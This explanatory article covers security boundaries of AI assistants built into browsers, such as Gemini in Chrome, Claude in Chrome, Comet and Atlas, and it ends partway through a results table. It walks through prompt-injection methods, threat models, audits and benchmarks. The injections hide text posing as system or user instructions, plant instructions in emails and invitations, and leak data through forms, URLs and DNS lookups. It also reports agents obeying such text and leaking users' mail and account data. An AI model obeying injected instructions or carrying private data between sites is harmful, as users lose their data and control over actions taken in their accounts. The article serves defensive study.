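# Trust boundaries between AI assistants and the browsers or apps they run in

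## How an AI assistant runs inside a browser or app

An AI assistant is a language model with tools that read content or take actions for a user. Software companies now build assistants into programs people already work in, such as browsers, office suites and code editors. The program an assistant runs in is called its host. Google's Chrome hosts Gemini, Microsoft's Edge hosts Copilot, and Perplexity designed its Comet browser around its own assistant. In an agentic browser, the assistant can read pages and may also click, type and navigate. An assistant that carries out several steps by itself is usually called an agent.

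OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025 and closed it on August 9, 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that the company was moving its browsing features into the ChatGPT desktop app, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* page confirms that the browser no longer receives updates. Atlas still matters here because researchers did much of their published testing on it.

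An AI assistant in a browser raises security concerns because people use the browser for their bank, medical records and mail, and they stay logged in. The security firm Trail of Bits warned in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that an agent added to the browser gets the same access to data and credentials as the user. Browsers already contain many trust boundaries, which are points where data or commands pass between parts of a system that should not fully trust each other. An assistant adds new boundaries and can carry data across the old ones.

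### One request, from click to answer

Most hosts show the assistant in a side panel beside the web page. When a user clicks "summarise this page" there, the host must first turn the page into something a model can read. The simplest method is to copy out the text, as Firefox does. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) found in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that Firefox's summary button creates an ordinary prompt containing the page's title, its text and a request for a concise summary. The user can see this prompt in the chat window.

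An assistant that acts on a web page must find the buttons as well as read the text. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) draws on experience running a company that makes such an agent to compare ways of representing the page. A screenshot resembles what the user sees, but models often miss small targets such as the days in a calendar. The Document Object Model, or DOM, is the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. It is exact but long, and in one example a single form field takes more than 100 lines of markup. Browsers also keep an accessibility tree for screen readers, which reduces the same field to a few lines with a label and a reference number. Many websites label their controls badly, though, so Vardanyan's agent combines the accessibility tree with occasional screenshots.

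The assistant's software then sends data to the server where the model runs, typically the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, the page content and the earlier conversation. The model receives all of this as one input.

For a summary, the server returns text, the side panel displays it, and the request ends. For a longer task, the model returns a tool call, a structured request for one operation, such as clicking a numbered element or opening an address. Software on the host's side carries out the call, reads the page again and sends the result back to the server. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer. The model never clicks anything directly, so the host's software can refuse a call. Vardanyan argues that safety limits belong in that software's ordinary code rather than in the model's judgment.

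Chrome adds a check inside the loop. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a planning model that reads page content and proposes the next action. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then compares the proposed action with the user's goal and approves or vetoes it. The critic sees only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered page, so that text on the page cannot influence it directly. After a veto, the planner can try another plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

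Some of the page's content stays on the company's servers after the assistant answers. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, a guide to the add-on that connects its Codex agent to Chrome, the company stores whatever enters the agent's context, including page text, screenshots and tool calls, but keeps no separate complete record of the agent's actions in the browser. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, side-panel sessions on several plans are saved to the user's account, so a user can start a conversation beside a web page and continue it on a phone. A summary of a private page can therefore remain in the account after the tab is closed.

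### Origins, cookies and logged-in sessions

Without an assistant, what one website can do to another depends mainly on their origins. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* defines an origin as the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address, so the unencrypted and encrypted versions of the same site (http on port 80, https on port 443) count as two origins. The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops scripts from one origin from reading or changing another origin's content. CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter in a Berkeley course textbook, gives the example of a user who has Gmail and a malicious site open at the same time. The policy prevents the malicious site from accessing the user's mail. The rule also applies within a single tab. If a page embeds a page from another origin in a frame, as many do with advertisements, the browser isolates the two pages from each other.

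According to W3C, the same-origin policy generally lets one origin send information to another but not receive information from it. A ban on sending would also ban links between websites, which the web depends on.

This gap matters because of cookies. When a user logs in, the website gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the logged-in session. The browser attaches the cookie to later requests to that site, so the server recognises the user without asking for the password again. Anyone who can make the browser send requests, or read the pages that come back, may be able to act in the user's account.

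In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the browser send a request to another site, such as the user's bank. Because the browser may attach the user's real cookie, the bank's server can carry out a transfer that the user never intended. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* recommends several defences, including an unpredictable token that the site places in its own pages and checks for in each request.

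In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script to run in another site's pages, often because the site displays input from strangers without filtering it. The browser treats the script as the site's own, so the same-origin policy does not stop it from reading the page or acting in the user's account.

### Extensions and privileged pages

Two kinds of software in the browser have more privileges than ordinary web pages. The first is the browser extension, an add-on that runs with permissions the user has granted. Extensions reach web pages through content scripts, which can read a page, change it and pass information to the rest of the extension, according to Google's *Content scripts*. Chrome runs each content script in an "isolated world" so that its variables do not conflict with those of the page or of other extensions. The isolation is only partial, because the page and the content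 script share the same DOM. A page can use the DOM to pass messages to the script, which may forward them to the rest of the extension. An extension that acts on such messages has to check where they came from.

The browser's own components have more privileges than extensions. Parts of Chrome's interface, including the settings screen, are built with HTML and JavaScript, like any website, but Chromium's *WebUI Explainer* describes them as having "super powers" to manage the browser. A normal page runs in a sandboxed process without access to files. Chrome gives the extra powers only to pages at specific internal addresses. Those pages can exchange messages with the main browser process, which has far wider privileges.

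Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the result as a hierarchy. An extension may modify web pages, which rank below it, but it may not control other extensions or the browser itself. AI side panels complicate this order because they can load a web application into a privileged part of the browser. The Gemini web app has no special powers in an ordinary tab, but when Chrome loads it in the Gemini panel, it can read local files, take screenshots and use the camera and microphone. The same code from the same address needs very different protection depending on where it runs, and a developer who checks only the address will miss the difference.

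### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The rules described so far govern code and requests, but an assistant can also act on plain language, which no browser rule was written to address. When a user asks for a summary of an article, the model receives the user's words and the article's text together. The article's author might include a sentence, perhaps hidden from human readers, that asks the assistant to do something quite different. Text from an untrusted source that the model treats as instructions is called prompt injection.

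The text can come from someone other than the website's owner. Parker says it can appear in places such as user reviews and third-party content in frames, and acknowledges that a planning model exposed to web content is "inherently vulnerable" to it. Training models to ignore such text helps, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe an arms race in which new attacks keep defeating known defences. Vardanyan concludes that even a 1% rate of vulnerability is too high for an agent with the user's full privileges in banking, email and company systems.

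"Confused deputy" is an older security term for a program that uses its authority on behalf of the wrong party. In cross-site request forgery, the browser is the deputy because it attaches the user's cookie to a request that an attacker designed. An assistant that obeys an injected instruction is also a confused deputy, but its authority is broader. An attacker who forges a request usually can't read the reply, because the same-origin policy hides it, but an assistant may be able to read one site, decide what to do next, and then act on another.

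In a standard browser, according to the University of Washington's account of the research, users carry information between tabs themselves, for example by copying an account number from one page to another. An agent can do this for them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that if the agent reads across origins and also follows injected instructions, the same-origin policy becomes only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. How often an agent does both varies greatly among the seven agentic browsers they compared.

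### The main types of assistant

The damage a confused assistant can do depends on how its developers connected it to the host. The most restrictive design gives the model only the page's text. Firefox's chatbot sidebar, which lets the user choose among several companies' models, was the clearest case in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests of January and February 2026. The model received the text of the outer page after the user clicked the summary button. It did not receive the content of embedded frames and could not look at other tabs, type or click, so an injected instruction could distort the summary but could not make the assistant act on the page. Even this design exposes private material, because the text comes from the page as the logged-in user sees it. Summarizing an inbox, for example, sends the inbox's text to the model.

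In a second design, the assistant is part of the browser and can take actions. Gemini in Chrome has the widest reach of these assistants. In late January 2026 Google added a mode called auto browse, which lets Gemini carry out tasks on websites, and Google promotes its ability to use shared tabs, open documents and work applications. In the tests Gemini could read embedded frames from other origins and text the user had typed into a form, but not the hidden characters in a password field. It could read additional tabs with the user's permission. Because Google controls both the assistant and the browser, it can enforce limits in the browser itself. For example, Chrome can withhold content from the model entirely, and Parker states that the model has no direct access to stored passwords even when Chrome uses one to sign in.

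Companies that do not own the browser can offer an extension instead. Claude in Chrome, which Anthropic earlier called Claude for Chrome, is available on all its paid plans. Anthropic publishes the list of permissions that the extension requests and a reason for each:

| Chrome permission | What Anthropic uses it for |
|---|---|
| scripting | reading text on web pages |
| debugger | clicking, typing and taking screenshots |
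| tabs | opening, closing and switching tabs |
| downloads | saving files from websites and opening them |
| nativeMessaging | working with Anthropic's programs on the same computer |

The Claude in Chrome extension can do more than the stated reasons for its permissions describe. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that it would run JavaScript at their request, both in the main page and inside frames from other origins, which none of the other assistants they tested would do. They considered this the most dangerous capability an agent might have. OpenAI's Codex extension asks for similarly broad access, including permission to read and change all the user's data on all websites. Chrome grants an extension's listed permissions when the user installs it, so in both products the narrower limits come from the assistant's own software. By default, Codex asks before it uses a new website. Anthropic's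 *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three approval modes, which range from asking before each action to not asking at all.

The last type runs in an office or desktop program, outside the browser. The ChatGPT desktop app, to which OpenAI directed former Atlas users, has its own built-in browser. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, this browser does not share cookies with the user's Chrome profile. The assistant therefore starts without the user's existing logins, although the user can sign in to websites there. OpenAI recommends the Chrome extension for tasks that need those existing logins. Because of this separation, an injected instruction in the built-in browser cannot use an account the user has signed in to only in Chrome.

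Besides accessing websites, the app can operate other desktop programs through an optional feature called Computer Use. OpenAI says this feature needs the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions on a Mac. The August 20, 2026 release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* describe a new plugin that can search the user's conversations in Apple Messages and draft or send messages. The same-origin policy doesn't apply to desktop programs, so the operating system or the app has to keep the assistant's access to text messages separate from its access to work documents.

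### Who gave the command?

A browser can decide whether a script may read a page by comparing their origins. Ordinary language has no origin label, so a model receives the same words, "send this to my accountant", whether the user typed them or a stranger put them on a web page.

Legitimate commands can also reach the assistant without the user typing them. The summary button in Firefox writes the prompt for the user. Claude in Chrome can run a saved prompt on a schedule, or take on a browser task that the user started in another of Anthropic's programs. Some websites now offer the assistant their own tools, which OpenAI's desktop app discovers automatically and makes available only on the page that provides them. Each of these features gives commands another route into the assistant, and another party may be able to use it. A developer or reviewer therefore has to ask, for every route, how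 the assistant can verify that a command came from the user.

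## Mapping who can send the assistant instructions and where its data can go

A threat model describes a system's parts, the data that passes between them and the people who might interfere. Developers use it to decide where their software needs checks. For an AI assistant, it has to show who can add text to the language model's input and where the assistant can send what it has read. To steal the user's private data, an attacker usually needs both a way to get instructions to the model and a place to receive the data.

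### Four zones and four flows

In January 2026 Trail of Bits published a threat model meant to fit most agentic browsers. It has four trust zones:

- The chat context is the part of the assistant that runs on the user's computer, including the conversation history and the loop that chooses the next tool.
- Third-party servers run the language model. User data that reaches them has left the user's control.
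- Browsing origins are the websites the user visits. Each is a separate zone with its own private data.
- The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' websites and malicious documents.

Every tool the assistant can use moves data between zones. Trail of Bits sorts the unwanted movements into four classes:

| Flow | Where the data goes | Tools that cause it |
|---|---|---|
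| INJECTION | from the external network into the chat context | fetching a web page, attaching a PDF |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | from browsing origins into the chat context, and on to the model's server | reading an online account, searching the browsing history |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | from the chat context into browsing origins | logging the user in, adding to the browsing history |
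| CTX_OUT ("context out") | from the chat context to the external network | opening a web address, clicking or typing on a page |

One tool can cause several data flows. When an assistant opens a web page, the address goes out to the network and the page's text comes back into the chat. If the browser attaches the user's cookie to the request, that text may be private.

Each flow does limited harm by itself. INJECTION alone can only change what the assistant tells the user. In one test, the researchers used a text file on GitHub and a PDF to make an assistant claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. A false answer can still lead someone to a bad decision, but no data leaves the browser. CTX_IN happens even in an ordinary inbox summary, and alone it sends nothing to an attacker. CTX_OUT happens whenever the assistant opens a link, and the request reveals little unless someone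 has told the assistant to put private data in it.

The serious harm comes from combinations. With INJECTION and CTX_OUT, an attacker can tell the assistant to send out what is already in the conversation, and the researchers leaked chat content this way. When they added CTX_IN, the assistant first fetched data from a website where the user was logged in and then sent it out. This worked because the browsers reused the user's cookies for the assistant's requests. In another version, the assistant ran a web search, and the personalised results revealed roughly where the user was.

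INJECTION and REV_CTX_IN can harm the user without the assistant sending any data to the attacker. One malicious page made the assistant silently log the user in to an attacker-controlled account. The user could then enter private information, believing the account was their own. The same two flows can also fill the user's browsing history with illegal sites they never chose to visit.

The researchers also took data from an Instagram account by sending its owner a direct message. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the assistant followed the instructions in the attacker's message and collected contact names or pieces of other messages. Trail of Bits lists only INJECTION and CTX_OUT for this attack, but by its own definition CTX_IN also occurred, since private data from a website entered the chat. The attack is easy to misclassify because the attacker's text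 and the user's data came from the same site.

CTX_OUT, the flow of data out of the assistant, is hard to block. Some assistants could contact only approved sites, but the researchers still got data out through domain-name lookups and search queries. Trail of Bits therefore counts any tool that can make a web request or change a web page as a way for data to leave.

Trail of Bits suggests a safeguard for each flow. Running the assistant's tools in a separate browser session, without the user's cookies, stops CTX_IN and REV_CTX_IN, but the assistant can no longer work in the user's accounts. Showing the user the exact text that enters the chat can expose a hidden injection, though the firm doubts that people will read long documents carefully. For CTX_OUT, it proposes a rule based on the origins of everything in the conversation. The vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so Trail of Bits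 did not name the products it tested, and outsiders cannot check which of these flaws remain.

### Several authors on one page

The four-zone model treats each website as a single zone. That works for scripts, which the browser already separates by origin, but the text on one page may come from many people. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose product page contains the shop's own text, reviews by strangers and the customer's saved card details. A review could trigger a purchase if the assistant trusts everything from that origin, but an assistant that trusts none of it has to ask the user before every important step.

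The browser can't easily tell who wrote the text on a page. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, cites earlier measurements that found third parties on 92% of web pages and 66 third parties on the median site among the top thousand. When a third party's script writes text directly into a page, the browser attributes the text to the site itself. On 1,270 real web pages, Iqbal found that the browser misattributed 58.7% of third-party elements this way. The site's owner may not know what those scripts will write, because they load further scripts while the page is open.

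Data can also leak within a single origin. Zverev and colleagues point out that an assistant could copy confidential information from a user's account into a public comment on the same website. A threat model for an assistant therefore has to record who can read and write each part of a site, as well as the site's address.

### The audit of Comet

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. The auditors did the work in April 2025 and published it in February 2026 in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*. They mapped only two zones: the user's computer, which held the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which held the chat and agent sessions.

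Such a simple map does not separate one website from another, since the cookies for every site are in the same zone. The auditors found the dangerous paths by listing the assistant's tools. Comet's assistant could fetch the content of a web address, control the browser and search the browsing history, and each tool carried data between the two zones. An attacker who could influence the assistant might use these tools to take private data from logged-in accounts or to act as the user.

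The auditors then tested those paths with Gmail as the target. In every test, the user asked Comet to summarise an attacker-controlled page, and the user's emails ended up on the attacker's server. The assistant trusted text on the page disguised as summarising instructions, a security check, a system message or a user request. It then used the browser's tools to access Gmail through the user's existing login. In terms of the later four-zone model, each attack combined INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT.

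The safety of someone's mail should not depend on a change as small as corrected spelling. One exploit worked only because the auditors had accidentally misspelled words in it. When they fixed the spelling, the assistant recognised the message as fraudulent.

Trail of Bits made five recommendations for companies that build AI into their products:

1. Map trust boundaries and data flows from the start of development.
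2. Keep system instructions, user input and external content at separate trust levels.
3. Test the product regularly against a growing library of injection techniques.
4. Give the assistant only the permissions that its main job requires.
5. Validate and monitor what the assistant reads, as with any other untrusted input.

The fourth helps most when the model has already been fooled, because an assistant that cannot open Gmail cannot leak mail from it.

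Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. Perplexity has also built a detector for malicious web content, and claims a 91% detection rate for prompt injection, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*. A detector makes injection less frequent, but it does not change what the assistant's tools can reach when an attack gets past it.

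### Who might attack, and what they control

After the zones and tools, a threat model lists the possible adversaries. They control different things, so a safeguard against one may do nothing against another.

Websites are the most obvious source of hostile text. An attacker may run the whole site or control only a review or an embedded frame on a legitimate one, and posting a review requires no technical access. Websites have long filtered user input by removing anything that could run as code, but Iqbal notes that an injection written in plain words passes through such filters unchanged.

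Researchers disagree about whether a defence should cover sites that the attacker runs. Zverev and colleagues include them. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) assumes an honest site owner, on the ground that visiting an outright malicious site is unsafe in any case. That assumption makes strong guarantees possible on a list of trusted sites. It is too optimistic for a general-purpose browser, because users follow links to unfamiliar sites every day. The attacks on Comet all began on a page that the attacker ran.

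The two papers agree more about the model. Both assume that an attacker who gets text into the model's input can choose its output. Real models often resist such attacks, so the assumption overstates how often they succeed. It is still useful in a design review because the reviewer can judge the product by what the surrounding software would let the model do if an attacker controlled its output.

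Someone may be able to send an assistant instructions through a link without controlling any web page. A prefilled prompt link is a web address with a parameter that places a prompt in the assistant's input box and, in some products, also submits it. The sender's words then reach the assistant through the input meant for the user, so a defence that only marks web pages as untrusted will miss them. Iqbal mentions crafted links that have already made agents leak email and calendar data.

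Another browser extension may change the pages that the assistant reads, or send messages to the assistant's extension. Google advises developers to declare which extensions and websites may contact theirs, and to check the sender of each message. An extension that was safe when the user installed it can become harmful later. Google warns that someone who takes over a developer's account could push malicious code to every user in an update.

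Another program on the same computer can do even more, and browser makers mostly decline to defend against it. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* argues that an attacker who can run software under the user's account can change program files and read all of the user's data, so no application can seriously defend against this. The project applies the same reasoning to malware that adds an extension from outside the browser. Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* lists local attacks among the reports that do not earn a reward.

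wts.dev's *How I "hacked" ChatGPT Atlas... and why it wasn't patched* disputes this reasoning for Macs. Apple's macOS largely prevents one app from inserting code into another, and it asks the user to approve each app's access to resources such as the microphone. The researcher found that another program could replace the browser component that the Atlas app started. Atlas trusted the replacement, and macOS treated it as part of Atlas, so it gained any access the user had given to Atlas. OpenAI decided not to patch the flaw. The researcher was disappointed but found the decision understandable, since companies that build on Chromium also inherit many local flaws that the Chromium project does not fix.

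OpenAI has since retired Atlas, but the researcher noted that the attack also worked on a copy the user had stopped opening, so old copies may still be worth removing. The disagreement also matters for other assistants, because a desktop assistant may have permission to record the screen and control other programs. A hostile program could do more by using those permissions than by using an ordinary browser's. A company can reasonably leave local attacks out of its threat model, but it should say so and consider how much more damage they could do through its assistant.

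The last adversary is a web page that has broken out of the normal limits on scripts. Pages run in sandboxed processes called renderers. If a page exploits a memory bug in the browser's engine, the attacker can run any code inside that page's renderer. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* accepts that this will sometimes happen and warns that a compromised renderer can forge internal messages and impersonate an extension's content script.

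Chromium's main browser process is still meant to contain the damage from a compromised renderer. The renderer should not be able to read another site's cookies, passwords or stored data. It also should not be able to fake the address a message came from, because the browser process determines that itself. Some protections are unfinished. For example, Chromium does not yet stop a compromised renderer from faking the user gestures that give a website extra abilities, such as opening unlimited pop-up windows.

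### When a page-rendering process is compromised

An assistant can undo much of this containment. *Site Isolation is Dead*, a study by Lee, Keum and colleagues presented at a 2026 security conference, examined two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions. The extensions ranged from Nanobrowser, which automates whole tasks, to Sider, a summarising tool that had six million users.

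All nine products separated their work in a similar way. The user types a request in a task panel. The panel passes it to a trusted background component, which contacts the language model and directs the agent's actions. Web pages run in separate renderer processes, along with any content scripts. The two sides exchange messages through the main browser process.

This separation protects the assistant from ordinary scripts on a web page, which cannot use the extension's message channels or read its storage. It is also meant to protect the assistant from a renderer that an attacker has taken over. It failed because the background components acted on any internal message that contained a prompt, without checking that the task panel had sent it. Content scripts could send messages on the same channel, so a compromised renderer could pretend to be a content script and submit its own prompt.

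Eight of the nine products accepted forged prompts. The exception was WebPilot, which only reads and summarises certain pages and had no risky actions. In Nanobrowser, Eko and BrowserOS, an attacker could make the agent open addresses, click buttons and enter text on other websites. In demonstrations, the researchers took the abstract of an unpublished paper from a test copy of a conference website and sent a phishing email from a Gmail account.

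A second flaw exposed stored data in all nine products. Seven exposed the key that the user's assistant uses to pay for model access, and five exposed the chat history. HARPA AI kept its data in a type of storage that content scripts cannot open directly, but it also had a message channel that returned the data on request.

These attacks require a working exploit against the browser's engine, which most attackers don't have. The researchers used known bugs in an old version of Chromium, which an updated browser would have blocked. But Lee and colleagues counted, on average, at least one new Chrome vulnerability every two months from January 2023 to December 2025 that let an attacker run code in a renderer. According to Trail of Bits, many agentic browsers are weeks or months late with Chromium's security patches.

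In an ordinary browser, an attacker who has taken over a renderer usually needs another exploit to reach other websites. With these assistants, the attacker could skip that step because the agent already had permission to work across sites. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that here the attacker deceived ordinary code, and the language model only carried out what looked like a valid request.

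The main fix is a small change to make the background component accept prompts only from the address of its own task panel. It can check the address because the browser process attaches the true origin to each message. Google already tells extension developers to assume that an attacker may have written any message from a content script. Lee and colleagues also recommend blocking content scripts from the assistant's storage and giving them only the few values they need.

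Their last recommendation concerns ordinary prompt injection, which checking the sender cannot stop because the real user's request and the hostile page both reach the model legitimately. They kept web content away from the model that plans the task and had another model check each proposed action. In tests based on 100 web tasks, successful injections fell from 89% to zero in BrowserOS and from 52% to zero in Nanobrowser. With the defence, BrowserOS's completion rate on normal tasks fell from 20% to 14%, while Nanobrowser's hardly changed. The injected instructions only tried to make the agent open one address, so the tests provide little evidence about attackers who design their text to fool the checking model.

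The researchers reported the flaws to all the vendors. When they published, BrowserOS had addressed the reported issues and the others had not yet replied. BrowserOS had also redesigned its software so that the task panel sent prompts to a small server on the user's own computer. This moved the trust boundary but added no check on who was sending the prompt. Lee and colleagues found that any malicious web page could send forged prompts to the server, without the browser exploit and rare skills that the earlier attack had required.

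### An example with mail and calendar

Consider an invented product, a browser side panel that answers questions about the user's mail and calendar, sends replies and arranges meetings. It can also open web pages to look up details such as a restaurant's address. Its developers could begin with a table like this one:

| Tool | Data in | Data out | Adversary | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's input box | a request from the user, or text from a link or another component | the request, to the model's server | sender of a link, another extension, compromised renderer | check which component sent the prompt, and let the user read it before it runs |
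| Search mail | private messages and text from strangers | message text, to the model's server | anyone who can email the user | fetch only the messages the task needs, and mark their text as untrusted |
| Read calendar | event notes, guest lists and invitations | event text, to the model's server | anyone who can send an invitation | leave out invitations from unknown senders until the user accepts them |
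| Create or change an event | details chosen by the model | changes to the calendar, and invitations to guests | author of any text the model has read | show the guests and notes before sending invitations |
| Send mail | recipient and text chosen by the model | a message to any address | author of any text the model has read | show the recipient and full text before sending |
| Open a web page | the page's text | the address, including any data the model has put in it | the website and anyone who writes on it | use a session without the user's cookies, and restrict addresses written by the model |
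| Save conversations | earlier requests and answers | stored text, to the panel | compromised renderer, another program on the computer | close the storage to content scripts, and delete old conversations |

Flows from several rows can combine. A stranger's invitation can bring instructions into the chat when the assistant reads the calendar (INJECTION), and the mail search adds private messages (CTX_IN). The panel then has three obvious ways to send those messages out: an email, a web address or the notes in an invitation to a new guest. Developers may overlook the last route because creating an event looks like a private change to the user's own calendar. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* reports that researchers have already demonstrated the first step, with agentic browsers treating emails and calendar invitations as instructions.

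The developers cannot remove the first two flows, because the product has to read mail and invitations that other people wrote. They have more freedom to limit how data leaves, and could drop web access altogether or restrict it as Chrome does. Parker says Chrome limits web addresses written by the model to known, public ones, so it cannot hide private data in a new one. If every message and invitation also needs the user's approval, a successful injection can still distort a summary, but it can't send mail to a stranger unnoticed. A rule that only compares origins would not be enough, because the assistant may read and send mail on the same website.

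The developers must also choose how the panel reads mail. If it reads the inbox web page, it receives the site's buttons, private messages and strangers' text together. A dedicated mail tool can keep more information about each message. Zverev and colleagues note that email headers can help establish whether the sender is authenticated and who was meant to read the message. The panel could use this information to treat a colleague's message differently from a stranger's, or to warn the user before it sends a private message to someone outside the original conversation. Headers are not enough on their own, because a trusted colleague may forward a message that a stranger wrote.

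## Limiting what the assistant can read and do across websites

The mail and calendar panel has only a few tools, and its developers can study each one. A general browser assistant has to work on any website the user opens, so its developers need rules that hold for sites they have never seen. Browsers already have such a rule for scripts, the same-origin policy, but an assistant can carry data between sites without triggering it.

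### How an assistant carries data between sites

The browser applies the same-origin policy when a script asks for data. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the check as involving a source page, which holds the data, and a sink page, where the data might end up. A script on the sink page may read the data only if both pages have the same origin.

An assistant can move the same data without any script requesting it. The host's software reads the source page, and the text enters the conversation history. The user then opens another site, and the assistant types text there that draws on that history. The browser permits both steps and has no record that connects them. The assistant may also have reworded the data, for example by summarizing a bank statement in one sentence about the user's debts, so that what it types matches nothing on the bank's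 page.

Wang and colleagues count a transfer between sites as a violation only if software makes it without the user's authorisation, because the same-origin policy has never stopped people from copying and pasting. Authorisation is harder to judge for an assistant than for a script. A user who asks an assistant to "book the hotel Anna recommended in her email" authorises some transfer between two sites but doesn't specify which details it may include.

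### Seven browsers compared

Roesner and Kohlbrenner measured how far assistants on the market could carry data in this way. They tested the latest stable version of each browser in late January and early February 2026 and presented the results in April. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without Agent Mode, the setting that let it act on web pages.

To find out which text reached each assistant's model, the researchers asked it which animals someone called Alice liked. Their test pages, on two different domains, gave different answers. An outer page said that she liked cats, a page embedded in it said horses, and a second tab said koalas. Other animals were in a hidden element, below the visible part of the page, or in text that appeared only if the browser used the user's cookie. The researchers also typed into a text box and a password box and asked the assistant what they had entered.

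The researchers recorded a capability if an assistant showed it even once. If it did not, they repeated the attempt at least three times in fresh chats. When an assistant never showed a capability, either the host had not given the model access or the model had declined to use it, and the tests could not always distinguish the two. The difference matters because an attacker may be able to persuade a model to stop refusing, but cannot make it repeat text it never received.

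The table shows seven of the sixteen properties they tested.

| Assistant | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Reads text the user typed | Reads hidden password characters | Types when the user asks | Types when the page asks | Uses past chats across tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | no | with permission | no | no | no | no | no |
| Atlas | no | only through chat memory | yes | no | with permission | with permission | yes |
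| Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | no | if logged in | if logged in | yes | yes | yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | yes | with permission | yes | no | yes, in auto browse | no | yes |
| Claude in Chrome | yes | with permission | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Copilot in Edge | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Firefox | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Comet | yes | no | yes | no | yes, except passwords | no | yes |

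The column on typing when the page asks comes from a deliberately simple test. The researchers told each assistant to take whatever actions the page specified, and the page contained instructions to fill in two boxes. Atlas in Agent Mode filled them in, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. The refusals came from the models' safety training, so a more sophisticated injection might still have worked on those three.

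Brave, Edge and Firefox restricted their assistants more tightly. None of the three assistants typed on a page, and the browsers withheld all embedded frames from the model, even frames from the page's own origin, which the same-origin policy would allow. Firefox displays the prompt it builds, so the researchers could see that the software left the frames out. For Edge, they inferred this from Copilot's answers, which consistently showed no knowledge of any frames on the page. Edge protected the boundary between tabs much less well, because Copilot read tabs from different origins without asking first, which no other assistant did.

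All eight configurations could read pages as the logged-in user saw them, although Atlas in Agent Mode first needed a "logged in" setting. The tighter designs left an injected instruction fewer ways to send out private text.

### The theft from ChatGPT Atlas

The researchers demonstrated a complete data theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode. A hostile page embedded a page from another origin. When the user asked for a summary, Atlas read both pages, followed the hostile page's instructions and entered the summary into a form that sent it to the attacker.

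The attack also worked in the opposite direction, with a hostile embedded page taking content from the page around it. This version is more worrying because ordinary pages embed advertisements all the time. In contrast, an attacker can rarely embed someone's bank account, because many sensitive sites refuse to appear inside other sites' pages and browsers may withhold their cookies there. The University of Washington compares the attack to an advertisement on an email site taking information from the user's messages.

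OpenAI declined the researchers' report. Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same theft because all three could read frames from other origins and type on pages. The researchers did not find a working injection for these three, but they did not try to develop a sophisticated one.

An attacker could also use the assistant to change another site. In a partial demonstration, instructions in an embedded frame led Claude to run JavaScript that altered the outer page, which had a different origin. The researchers first had to confirm the action in the chat, so the attack still required the user's approval.

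Chat memory can also carry data from one website to another. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list animals from several of the pages the researchers had visited earlier. If one of those pages had contained a lie about Alice, Comet might have repeated it without any prompt injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a more serious possible attack, in which a phishing site gives a false telephone number for the user's bank and the assistant later offers it as the real one. They did not carry out that attack, but they saw the assistant in Atlas confuse which page its information had come from. Claude did not save its browser conversations at the time of the tests. Anthropic now saves them on several plans, so the "no" in the last column may be out of date.

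The researchers' paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner's public question-and-answer page, updated on April 15, asks users to "proceed with caution." It warns particularly about Claude's extension because the extension can run JavaScript on other sites.

### How often private data leaks

The Washington team established what each assistant could do, but not how often an attack would succeed. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published SOPBench, a benchmark that measures the success rate. It pairs ten kinds of source page, including a shop, a bank, an email account and a pharmacy, with five kinds of sink page, modelled on X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, for a total of 50 pairs. Most of the pages are imitations that GPT-5.4 generated with invented personal data, so the tests exposed no real user.

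In each attack, the user first asks the assistant to do something with private information on the source page. The user then moves to the sink page and asks for something harmless, such as a reply to a post. The attacker has already written a request for the private information on the sink page. On the imitation of Google Forms, the attacker owns the whole form, but on a site like Reddit, the attacker may have written only a comment. The benchmark counts a run as a violation only if the exact data the attacker asked for appears on the sink page, so it misses partial or paraphrased leaks.

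The researchers tested two older research systems, VisualWebArena and SeeAct, and three newer browsers: BrowserOS, Comet and Atlas. The table shows how often data from the shopping account reached each sink when they wrote the injected text by hand.

| Browser and model | X | Discord | GitHub | Reddit | Google Forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, GPT-5.4 | 90% | 80% | 93% | 90% | 63% |
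| SeeAct, GPT-5.4 | 93% | 87% | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| BrowserOS, GPT-5.4 | 66% | 57% | 71% | 42% | 100% |
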